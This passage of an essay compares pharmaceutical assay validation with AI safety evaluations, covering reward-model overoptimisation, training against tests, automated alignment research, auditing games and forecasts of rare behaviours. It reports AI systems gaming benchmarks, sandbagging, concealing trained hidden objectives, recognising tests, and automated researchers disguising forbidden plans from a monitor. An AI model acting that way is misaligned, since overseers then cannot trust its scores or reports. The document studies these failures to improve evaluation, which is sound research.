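To compare different amounts of optimisation, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward, counted from zero at the start:

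Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects how much the early optimisation helps, and β how quickly further optimisation goes wrong. Both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. With the purely illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

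| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Gao and his co-authors proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they already had.

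Under the normal model, the gold reward can't fall, yet it fell even under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which strong optimisation finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Selecting and training therefore differ partly in degree. Selection can only pick from what the original model would write, and the number of answers it needs rises very fast. In the table, someone would have to generate 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. In the second formula,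 the gold reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. If the formula held that far, a run that peaked after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

Reinforcement learning wasn't worse than best-of-n in every respect, however. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold reward before that reward began to fall.

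Better proxies delayed the decline in gold reward. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data generally gave higher gold rewards, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early. The researchers calculated that collecting new labels and retraining the proxy during the run should help, but their calculation rests on simplifying assumptions they had not tested.

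The experiment can't show what happens when the labels misrepresent what people want, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The models were also too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall therefore seems better established than the exact shape of the curve.

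Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much more preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing among answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, the expected true gain can be no larger than

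σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

When K is smaller than the logarithm, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the data. When the logarithm is smaller, the data set the ceiling, and moving further from the original model can't raise it. A developer should therefore let the permitted divergence grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling set by the data by only 37%.

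Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and the difference was not significant. Under either fit, the returns to extra data diminish quickly.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting existing answers, but they didn't train a policy or use preferences from people. Their bound describes a gain that levels off, so it doesn't explain the fall that Gao's team saw.

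### Training on scenarios like the test

A reward model covers a broad range of requests, but a safety evaluation may contain only a few kinds of scenario, so a model trained until it passes can learn to do well in those scenarios alone.

Anthropic tried this with its blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to act well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in the evaluation. The measured rate of blackmail fell considerably, but the model did no better on an automated assessment made up of tests not used in training. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

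A compound that counters only the stimulus, like the one that kept the poison out of the neurons, gives the same pattern of results. The dilemmas in the blackmail test correspond to the stimulus, and a model can learn to respond to that kind of dilemma without changing how it behaves in general.

A misleading compound doesn't change the screen, so the laboratory can still use the same assay on the next compound. The AI case is worse in this respect, because once a developer has trained a model on an evaluation, she can no longer use that evaluation to learn much about the model. If she puts the same examples into the training data for its successors, she can't use the evaluation to learn much about them either.

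The model might also learn to tell when it is being tested. Training rewards good behaviour in test-like situations, so a model that behaved well only in those situations would earn the full reward. The model's score would then rise along with its evaluation awareness, and the developer would see only the score. The held-out assessment might not reveal this if the model also recognised it as a test.

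### Ten failures and several tests at once

A broader set of tests should leave fewer shortcuts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. For up to 48 hours, they read the literature, proposed training methods, ran them on a small open model and saw the resulting scores.

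Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 90% scored 75%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero overall.

The automated researchers knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test examples, and the rules forbade training on benchmark data. So they weren't training on the test, as Anthropic had with the blackmail dilemmas. They designed each new method based on the previous scores, much as chemists do when optimising a hit.

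Chen and his co-authors checked the results outside those benchmarks in several ways:

- A further benchmark, which the automated researchers didn't know about, tested each failure in a new setting. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- Petri, an automated audit, invented new scenarios and held conversations of one, three or five turns with the model. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation.
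- The team applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the hidden benchmark largely remained.

The Petri audit is the most independent of these checks because the team did not use it to make any of their choices. They did use the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit and to try on larger models, so it was no longer fully independent for those methods. They did not use it to choose the top method.

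Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best automated method closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for ideas from human researchers. The comparison was hardly fair, because the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

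### Why one benchmark was not enough

The team then repeated the work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. This time the automated researchers optimised a single benchmark, and their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks of the same failure, the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. A plain average of the three would be about 20%, which looks like modest progress. The geometric scoring rule would give zero.

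A larger version of the experiment, using requests that try to trick a model into giving harmful help, had the same result. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and the median researcher's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues ran each team's winning method on three benchmarks it hadn't been scored on, the average change was close to zero for all three teams.

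A method that exploits the format of one benchmark scores well on that benchmark but poorly on others. Using several benchmarks from the start steers the search away from such methods, much as using a second poison did in the Parkinson's screen.

But the two poisons caused the same kind of injury, and several benchmarks may likewise share a weakness. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by requiring every benchmark to differ from the others in at least one of its subject, source, grader or form of interaction, but two benchmarks could still share a grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the Petri audits, and it comes from the same developer as the model that designed the methods. If the two models have similar blind spots, a method could pass the audit by exploiting them.

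The methods made the models worse in ways that the safety scores didn't measure. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but scores for following instructions still fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check had too few questions to detect drops of that size reliably. A drug can likewise improve its target symptom while causing harm that the main assay doesn't measure. The predecessor of risdiplam, for example, harmed the retinas of monkeys.

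Some automated researchers also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these, the researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score through random variation. In others, it copied a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 became a reported result. The automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that one more intent on a high score could do more damage.

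### How far the improvements reach

These results suggest that training against an evaluation does not have to produce a model that is good only at that evaluation, which is the worry raised by Goodhart's law. With several different tests and a rule that scores on every one must improve, the gains carried over to a hidden audit benchmark in all ten cases. Audit scores also tended to rise with scores on the optimised benchmarks, so further optimisation was still helping within the range tested.

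The hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the others, though, because Chen and colleagues chose each one to test the same mechanism in a new setting. For deception, the mechanism was lying under pressure, and they deliberately excluded cases where the model lies because it was told to. For power seeking, the hidden test was a new set of games from a benchmark that the automated researchers had already optimised for. Like the FDA's rat-cell tests of ivacaftor, these benchmarks show whether a treatment works on other versions of a known fault, but not whether it works on a different fault.

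Fixing one failure can make another worse. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant details of a request change, can reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines how this training affects models that researchers have deliberately given bad habits. Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that the training can strengthen tendencies a model already has.

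They therefore treated all ten failures together in a trial on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected any change that significantly worsened one of the failures or made the model more aware of being tested. The best version used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The search targeted Petri this time, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the audits of the smaller models.

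Besides variety in the tests, the choice of training material can help. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved results on alignment tests that looked nothing like the training material. Examples of good behaviour alone were often not enough, and the best results came from teaching the model to explain why the behaviour was right. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested the idea on a small scale with three trained behaviours, one as simple as putting the final answer in a box. Behaviour also carried over better there when the training included the reason for it.

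This is encouraging because the model couldn't have improved by memorising scenarios like those in the tests. But the results come from evaluations, so the stories may have taught it what an admirable AI does when somebody is watching.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the original model's internal activity on new prompts with its activity on the training prompts. The less alike the two were, the less the fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour on the new prompts. The study concerned harmful training, so this result may not apply to safety training. If it does, safety training will help least in the situations least like those the developer thought of.

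Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that people can already measure, and they didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. If nobody has described a failure, there is no benchmark for it to optimise, or related benchmark to reserve for testing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Automated researchers working on such tasks could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would then release a model that they wrongly believed was safe.

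## How can a test be validated before the real outcome is known?

A drug company chooses its assays years before a trial can show whether it chose well, and an AI developer decides whether to release a model before the public has used it. Both can check a test beforehand by comparing it with the real situation, part by part, and by running it on cases whose true answer they already know. The known cases usually give better evidence, but how much better depends on who picked them and how many there are.

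### Four dimensions

The headings used earlier to sort out why assays had failed come from a scheme that Scannell and colleagues designed for judging a test in advance. It has four dimensions:

- **Biological recapitulation** is how closely the test resembles the disease in patients, including its genetics, its symptoms and its response to drugs that are known to work or to fail.
- **Tests and endpoints** covers whether the doses, timing and measurements match those of a likely clinical trial, and whether the pass mark makes sense.
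- **Experimental and statistical hygiene** covers random allocation, blinding, sample size and whether the results repeat.
- **Domain of validity** is the set of diseases, treatments and outcomes for which the test's results are likely to hold.

A laboratory can do well on the first three and still use the test for the wrong question. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 large antibacterial screens, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against isolated proteins that bacteria need to survive. The screens yielded 16 hits, five leads and no broad-spectrum candidate worth a clinical trial. Scannell and colleagues think the main reason was that the compounds couldn't get into living bacteria, or that the bacteria pumped them out. The screens may have measured very well whether a compound acts on a protein, but their domain of validity did not extend to an infected patient.

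Improving a test on one dimension can also make it worse on another. The hepatitis C replicon contains only part of the virus, which reduces recapitulation, but with it laboratories could finally make repeatable measurements.

### The Framework to Identify Models of Disease

Researchers have traditionally judged animal models by their face, construct and predictive validity. *Levelling the Translational Gap for Animal to Human Efficacy Data* argues that these terms are so generic that people assess different models on different features. Scannell and colleagues cite a paper that found five definitions of "construct validity" in the literature on psychiatric drugs alone.

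Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2019), in *A standardised framework to identify optimal animal models for efficacy assessment*, reviewed how researchers had validated animal models and sorted what they found into eight domains. The result is the Framework to Identify Models of Disease (FIMD):

| Domain | What the assessor compares with patients |
|---|---|
| Epidemiology | Who gets the disease, for example at what age |
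| Symptoms and natural history | The signs of disease and how they develop |
| Genetics | The genes involved |
| Biochemistry | Molecular markers of the disease |
| Aetiology | The cause |
| Histology | The appearance of the tissue |
| Pharmacology | The response to drugs that work in patients and to drugs that don't |
| Endpoints | What the experiment measures |

Assessors rate the quality of reporting and the risk of bias separately. For Alzheimer's disease, Scannell and colleagues estimate that an expert would need several weeks to adapt the questions to the disease, and a week or two more for each rodent model. That work would cost little compared with getting a candidate into trials.

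But a long list of resemblances can mislead. The kidney cells that led to the drug risdiplam would fail in almost every domain of the framework. The framework can't show which matches are important, so its users still have to know that themselves.

Scannell and colleagues therefore prefer a scorecard to a single total. The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is itself informative, and the ratings can't be added meaningfully because a 4 out of 5 isn't equivalent to two ratings of 2. Fitting a formula that combines even three scores would require about 70 tests whose true performance was already known.

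They would rather have assessors give a number with a range than a rating. An assessor might say that the test's scores probably correlate at 0.7 with the outcome in patients, and that she is 90% sure the correlation is between 0.4 and 0.8. Others can then challenge her estimate and see how unsure she is. Ideally, disinterested experts would also write down what a good test looks like before they see the candidates.

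Current practice falls far short of this. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 investigator brochures, the documents companies prepare for doctors running a trial. Fewer than a third included any justification for the choice of animal model for efficacy, and none discussed alternatives.

### The same data, opposite conclusions

A mouse model can be checked by comparing its biochemical responses with those of patients. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared gene activity in people with severe inflammation and in mice meant to model it. Patients with different conditions had very similar responses, but the mouse models' responses resembled neither the patients' nor one another's. For genes that changed in patients, the R² between human and mouse responses was between 0.0 and 0.1, where 1 is a perfect match.

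*Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok et al., 2013) and *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Takao and Miyakawa, 2014) reached opposite conclusions from the same datasets.

The choice of which genes to compare mattered most. Seok and colleagues used the genes that changed significantly in humans, whether or not they also changed in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa used only those that changed significantly in both.

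A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of genes can affect the measured correlation between mice and patients. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients, half of them up and half down. In mice, 850 of these don't respond and 150 do, with 85% of the 150 moving in the same direction as in patients. If all the changes are the same size, the correctly calculated R² is 0.07 across the 1,000 genes and 0.49 across the 150.

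The first figure shows how much of the patients' response the mouse reproduces. The second shows whether genes that respond in both species respond the same way. A drug company would want to know how much of the mouse's response also occurs in patients. Neither selection of genes can show this, because both leave out the genes that change only in mice.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) made a third attempt in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*. They first extended Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the original data and found significant correlations in 121 of 137 comparisons. This result undermines the method, because a standard that nearly every pair of datasets meets can't help researchers choose a mouse model.

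Their own analysis used whole pathways, which are groups of genes that work together, and didn't first discard the genes that changed only a little. For each pair of datasets they asked how well the changed and unchanged immune pathways in one predicted those in the other:

| Datasets compared | Average predictive value | Pairs with a significant match |
|---|---|---|
| Human with human | 61% | 96% |
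| Human with mouse | 48% | 57% |
| Mouse with mouse | 44% | 47% |

The mouse models varied widely. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or infected by puncturing the bowel, matched most of the human datasets with an average of 62%, about as well as the human datasets matched each other. Mice given a bacterial toxin by stomach tube didn't match at all. The question of whether mice mimic human inflammation was probably too broad to answer.

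This is the most useful of the three analyses for someone choosing a model, but it also depends on the researchers' choices. Weidner and colleagues restricted it to immune pathways and had to set a cut-off for counting a pathway as changed. They also identified the best group of mice after seeing the scores, so some of the 62% may be due to chance.

All three analyses concern recapitulation, and none tested whether drugs that help these mice also help patients. A good match at one moment may not be enough. As Weidner and colleagues point out, sepsis begins with too much inflammation and later suppresses the immune system, so the right treatment may depend on the stage.

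### Calibration with drugs of known effect

A more direct check is to run the test on drugs whose effects in people are known. Scannell and colleagues call this pharmacological calibration. It can also be used to correct the pass mark, since even a test with good predictive validity will lead to bad decisions if the pass mark is too high or too low.

Calibration is more practical for liver toxicity than for efficacy because many drugs have injured patients' livers and companies still have to check every new drug for this risk.

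Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues calibrated a liver chip in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (2022). Many of them worked for Emulate, the company that makes the chip, and Scannell was also an author. The chip is made of clear, flexible polymer and has two channels separated by a porous membrane. Human hepatocytes grow in one channel and three other types of liver cell grow in the other, while fluid flows past them. The team dosed the chips for a week and checked whether the cells made less of the protein albumin, leaked a liver enzyme or showed visible damage. They then compared the lowest harmful concentration with the peak concentration in patients' blood.

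The 27 drugs came from three places:

- An industry consortium had proposed seven pairs, each made up of a drug that injures the liver and a chemically similar one that does so less or not at all.
- The consortium had also listed six more harmful drugs. The team tested four, replaced one that it couldn't buy, and left out pemoline because its toxicity involves immune cells that the chip doesn't contain.
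- The team added eight drugs that had injured patients after passing animal tests. Earlier work had shown that spheroids, small balls of liver cells that companies already use, predicted these eight poorly.

Outsiders picked most of the drugs, so the company had less chance to choose ones its product handles well. The people who dosed and scored the 870 chips did not know which drug was which. In all seven pairs, the more harmful drug damaged the chip at a lower multiple of the clinical concentration.

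The headline result was a sensitivity of 87%, the share of toxic drugs that the chip flagged, and a specificity of 100%, the share of safe drugs that it cleared. These figures come from the 18 drugs tested on cells from two donors:

| Analysis | Toxic drugs flagged | Safe drugs cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off taken from earlier work | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 3 |
| New cut-off, corrected for drug bound to protein | 13 of 15 (87%) | 3 of 3 |

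The team chose the new cut-off using the same data, to catch as many toxic drugs as possible without a false alarm. This inflates the chip's result, but only by one drug. Across all 27 drugs, using cells from the first donor alone, the chip flagged 17 of the 22 toxic drugs and cleared all five safe ones.

The specificity is much less certain than the sensitivity. A chip that wrongly flagged half of all safe drugs as harmful would still clear three safe drugs in a row one time in eight. Which drugs are actually harmful is also open to dispute. The consortium had proposed levofloxacin, an antibiotic, as the safer drug in a pair, but it ranks as harmful on the severity scale the team used, so it counts as one of the chip's two misses. One survey found less than one reported case of liver injury from levofloxacin per million people.

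Ewart and colleagues also estimated something close to predictive validity. Across the drugs tested on both donors' cells, the chip's results had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the severity of liver injury in patients. Without the correction for protein binding, the correlation was 0.43. The correction is reasonable, because only unbound drug acts on cells. But this one step in the analysis raised the correlation by 0.35, and Scannell and Bosley found that even a change of 0.1 matters a great deal. The drugs were also chosen to include clear contrasts, which tends to make the correlation higher than it would be for ordinary candidates.

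At one point Ewart and colleagues write that a toxic signal in the chip means a probability of about 87% that the compound would harm people. This confuses sensitivity with positive predictive value. Suppose 10% of a company's compounds are toxic to the liver. If the specificity really is 100%, every compound the chip flags is toxic. If it is 90%, only 49% of them are, and if it is 80%, only 33%. Three safe drugs are too few to determine which specificity is correct.

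### Adding a test and replacing one

All the toxic drugs in the liver-chip study had reached people, so they had passed animal tests. The study is therefore good evidence that the chip would detect some of the toxic drugs that animal tests miss. It can't show whether the chip would detect those that animal tests identify, because drugs that failed animal tests were not in the sample.

This matters for the FDA's plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibodies, which it set out in its April 2025 *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. The FDA assesses a new method for a stated context of use, which is close to a domain of validity. It also encourages companies to submit results from new methods alongside animal data. Emulate's chip entered an FDA pilot programme for such tools in 2024, which started a review but did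 not mean that the FDA had endorsed the chip.

Submitting data from both the new methods and animal tests will show how often they agree, but where they disagree, only results in people can show which was right. The FDA needs less evidence to drop a test that seldom changes a decision, because it has to know only that the test adds little. In draft guidance in December 2025, for example, it proposed letting makers of some antibodies shorten or skip long toxicity studies in monkeys.

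### Models with planted flaws

An AI developer who wants to calibrate a test for hidden deception has few natural examples. Unlike a toxicologist, she can make her own by training a model to have a particular flaw. She can then use that model as a positive control, checking whether the test detects the flaw. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and worms used in biology.

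In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Anthropic on invented documents describing supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal this aim.

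Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, examining the model's internal activity and provoking it with unusual prompts. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages as a customer would, did not find it.

The exercise, called an auditing game, resembles the blinded part of the liver-chip study, but it had only one positive control and no negative control. Every team examined the same flawed model, so the game couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly conclude that a sound model had a hidden aim.

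*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) used a larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. It measured how often an automated investigator found the behaviour with different tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone gave the investigator little help, so calibrating each part of an audit separately isn't enough.

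*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods on models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on tests, and on honest models. One team prepared five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones did. A little extra training restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. If the extra training had been tried only on positive controls, the models known to sandbag, it would have looked like an excellent test and its false positives would have gone unnoticed.

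### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

One objection to this method is that a flaw trained into a model in a few hours may stand out in ways that a flaw acquired during ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this. It compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and the difference in their internal activity revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. An auditor could therefore find such a flaw by noticing traces of the fine-tuning, much as a drug can score well by acting on the luciferase.

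The same work found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. In *AuditBench*, too, the investigator's success depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Flaws taught through invented documents were easier to find than flaws taught through examples of the behaviour, and training a model more heavily against confessing made its flaws harder to find. Some common ways of planting a flaw therefore make it easy to find, but the sandbagging game shows that a capable team can still miss planted flaws.

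If planted flaws are usually easier to detect than natural ones, a test that misses a planted flaw will probably miss natural ones too, so failing this control is a good reason to distrust the test. Passing it gives only an upper limit on how well the test will do with natural flaws. Developers who want a better estimate can plant the same flaw in several ways and check whether the test detects it each time.

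Evaluators could also use real failures, which removes any doubt about whether the flaw is realistic. The liver chip's positive controls were drugs that had injured people, and the nearest AI equivalent is a model that its developer withdrew, such as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A company that has kept that model can run every new sycophancy test on it and on the version it replaced. However, there are few such models, and a test designed with a known failure in mind may catch only that failure.

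### From a test sample to rare failures

Planted flaws can show whether a test detects a behaviour, but not how often the behaviour will occur once millions of people use the model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for extrapolating from a small test sample. The method estimates, for each prompt, the probability p that the model will produce the harmful behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, p can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even when p is far too small to show up in ordinary sampling. Most prompts have a negligible p, and the forecast relies on the few with the highest values.

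In their data, the highest p in a sample grew predictably with the number of prompts, n. For that highest p, −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n, so each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −log p by about the same factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a −log p of 20 (using natural logarithms), so that p is about two in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has a −log p of 14, or p of about one in a million. The factor for each tenfold increase in prompts is then 14/20, or 0.7. Three more tenfold increases bring −log p down to 14 × 0.7³ = 4.8. The worst of a million prompts would then produce the harmful behaviour about 0.8% of the time, although someone sampling replies to the original 1,000 would probably never have seen it.

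Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to make the forecasts, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. The forecasts were good enough to be useful. This is one of the few AI safety methods that researchers have tested at a larger scale than the one they fitted it to.

The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. If users ask for something new, or somebody deliberately searches for a prompt that triggers the behaviour, the worst case will occur sooner than the line predicts. The method also covers only behaviours that the developer has named and can score. Of the four dimensions, it greatly improves the statistics but does not extend the domain of validity.

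### What the European code of practice asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it commit to evaluating those models rigorously, with attention to internal validity (whether the result is right for the test conditions), external validity (whether it holds outside them) and reproducibility. They also commit to drawing out each model's full abilities and reducing the chance that it deceives its evaluators.

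Internal validity and reproducibility correspond to experimental hygiene, and external validity corresponds to recapitulation and endpoints. But the code sets no minimum for any of them. It also doesn't require every developer to try its tests on a reference set of flawed and sound models, which would be the equivalent of the consortium's list of drugs. A signatory can therefore argue that an evaluation has external validity without having measured it. That may be reasonable while the methods are so new, but it leaves regulators relying on judgement, much like doctors who read investigator brochures.

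### A scorecard for one evaluation

The developer with the sales scenarios could assess her evaluation in an afternoon. After fine-tuning, her model hid the fault in 20 of 1,000 new scenarios.

| Dimension | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Recapitulation | She tests the model that customers will use | Every scenario has the same plot, and the model may recognise it as a test |
| Tests and endpoints | The grader judges a whole answer, not the model's opinion of lying | The grader may reward a candid tone, and nobody measures what customers come to believe |
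| Hygiene | With 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is about 1.3% to 3.1% | One grader scored everything, and no person has checked a sample |
| Domain of validity | Sales talk about a product with a known fault | No evidence for legal letters, medical explanations or software |

The narrow interval is the least important entry, despite being the most impressive, because it describes only sampling uncertainty. If she had to estimate the evaluation's correlation with honesty in general use, she might say 0.3, with a 90% range from 0 to 0.6.

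Her easiest improvement would be to add a positive control. She could train a copy of the model to sound frank while still hiding the fault, and run it through the same 1,000 scenarios. If the grader reports a deception rate near 2% for that copy too, her original result shows only that the model has learned to sound frank.

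## Does understanding the mechanism make a test result more trustworthy?

With a positive control, the developer can check whether her grader catches a model that sounds frank while hiding the fault, but she can't learn how her own model behaves when somebody asks it for a legal letter. Suppose, though, that she knew which process inside the model had produced the deception, and that her fine-tuning had removed it. If the model would have used the same process when writing the letters, she could expect more honesty there too, without testing any.

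Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, give a medical version of this argument. A trial has excluded everyone over 60, and doctors have to decide whether its result applies to older patients. Because the bodily processes the drug relies on probably change slowly with age, doctors can be fairly confident that the result applies to a patient of 61, but much less confident that it applies to a patient of 90.

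People who don't understand the mechanism often fall back on simple induction, assuming that a result carries over unless they know of a reason why it shouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), Trott argues that this has the strange consequence that extrapolation is easiest to justify in fields where nobody knows enough to name a difference.

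Knowing the mechanism can also give doctors reason to doubt that a trial result applies to their patients. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients in ordinary practice. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger.

### The extrapolator's circle

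Steel calls the main difficulty with this approach the "extrapolator's circle". Researchers study a model, such as a mouse, because they can't learn enough by studying the target directly. To apply a result to the target, they need to know that the model resembles it in the respects that affect the result. But if they already know that much about the target, they seem not to need the model.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical experiment showing that X causes Y in one population through an intermediate step, Z. To confirm that the same mechanism operates in a second population, researchers would have to learn that X causes Z and that Z causes Y there. They could then tell from the second population alone whether X causes Y in it, so the experiment in the first would be redundant. The chain of translatability is open to the same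 objection because it requires a mechanism shared with the human disease.

Steel's solution is a procedure called comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model stage by stage, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Late stages are the most useful to compare, because an early difference affects the outcome only if it changes a later stage. If every route to the outcome passes through one late stage, a bottleneck, researchers can compare that stage and skip the ones before it.

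His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers could tell, in mice. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to it, but the exposed populations also had high rates of hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Nobody could ethically settle the matter by feeding people aflatoxin. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison:

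| | Mice | Rats | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of metabolism | Similar, but faster | Similar | Similar |
| Second stage | Detoxifies the product very effectively | Does not | Does not |
| Characteristic DNA mutations | Not the basis of the comparison | Found in living animals | Found in cells in a dish |

They concluded that rats were the better guide to humans. Trott adds that human cells carried more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in rats might be a lower limit for the effect in people. But he acknowledges that the human cells were in a dish while the rat cells were in living animals, and the dish may account for the difference.

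### Did Steel escape it?

Howick and colleagues think it does not. Researchers learned that the first stage was similar, and learned about the second stage, by studying human material. Howick and colleagues argue that once those studies existed, the rodent studies were redundant.

This seems too strong. The studies of human material covered metabolism and DNA damage, but none followed that damage through to a tumour, so the evidence for the last step came from rats. Researchers still had to assume that the damage has the same result in a human liver, but that is a smaller assumption than assuming that people respond to aflatoxin as rats do. Steel's procedure reduces how much researchers have to assume, but doesn't eliminate it.

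A more damaging objection is that researchers can't easily tell whether they have found a bottleneck. Doctors once gave certain heart-attack patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats, reasoning that fewer extra beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients taking encainide or flecainide died of a disturbed rhythm or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs were affecting the heart in some way that the theory had left out.

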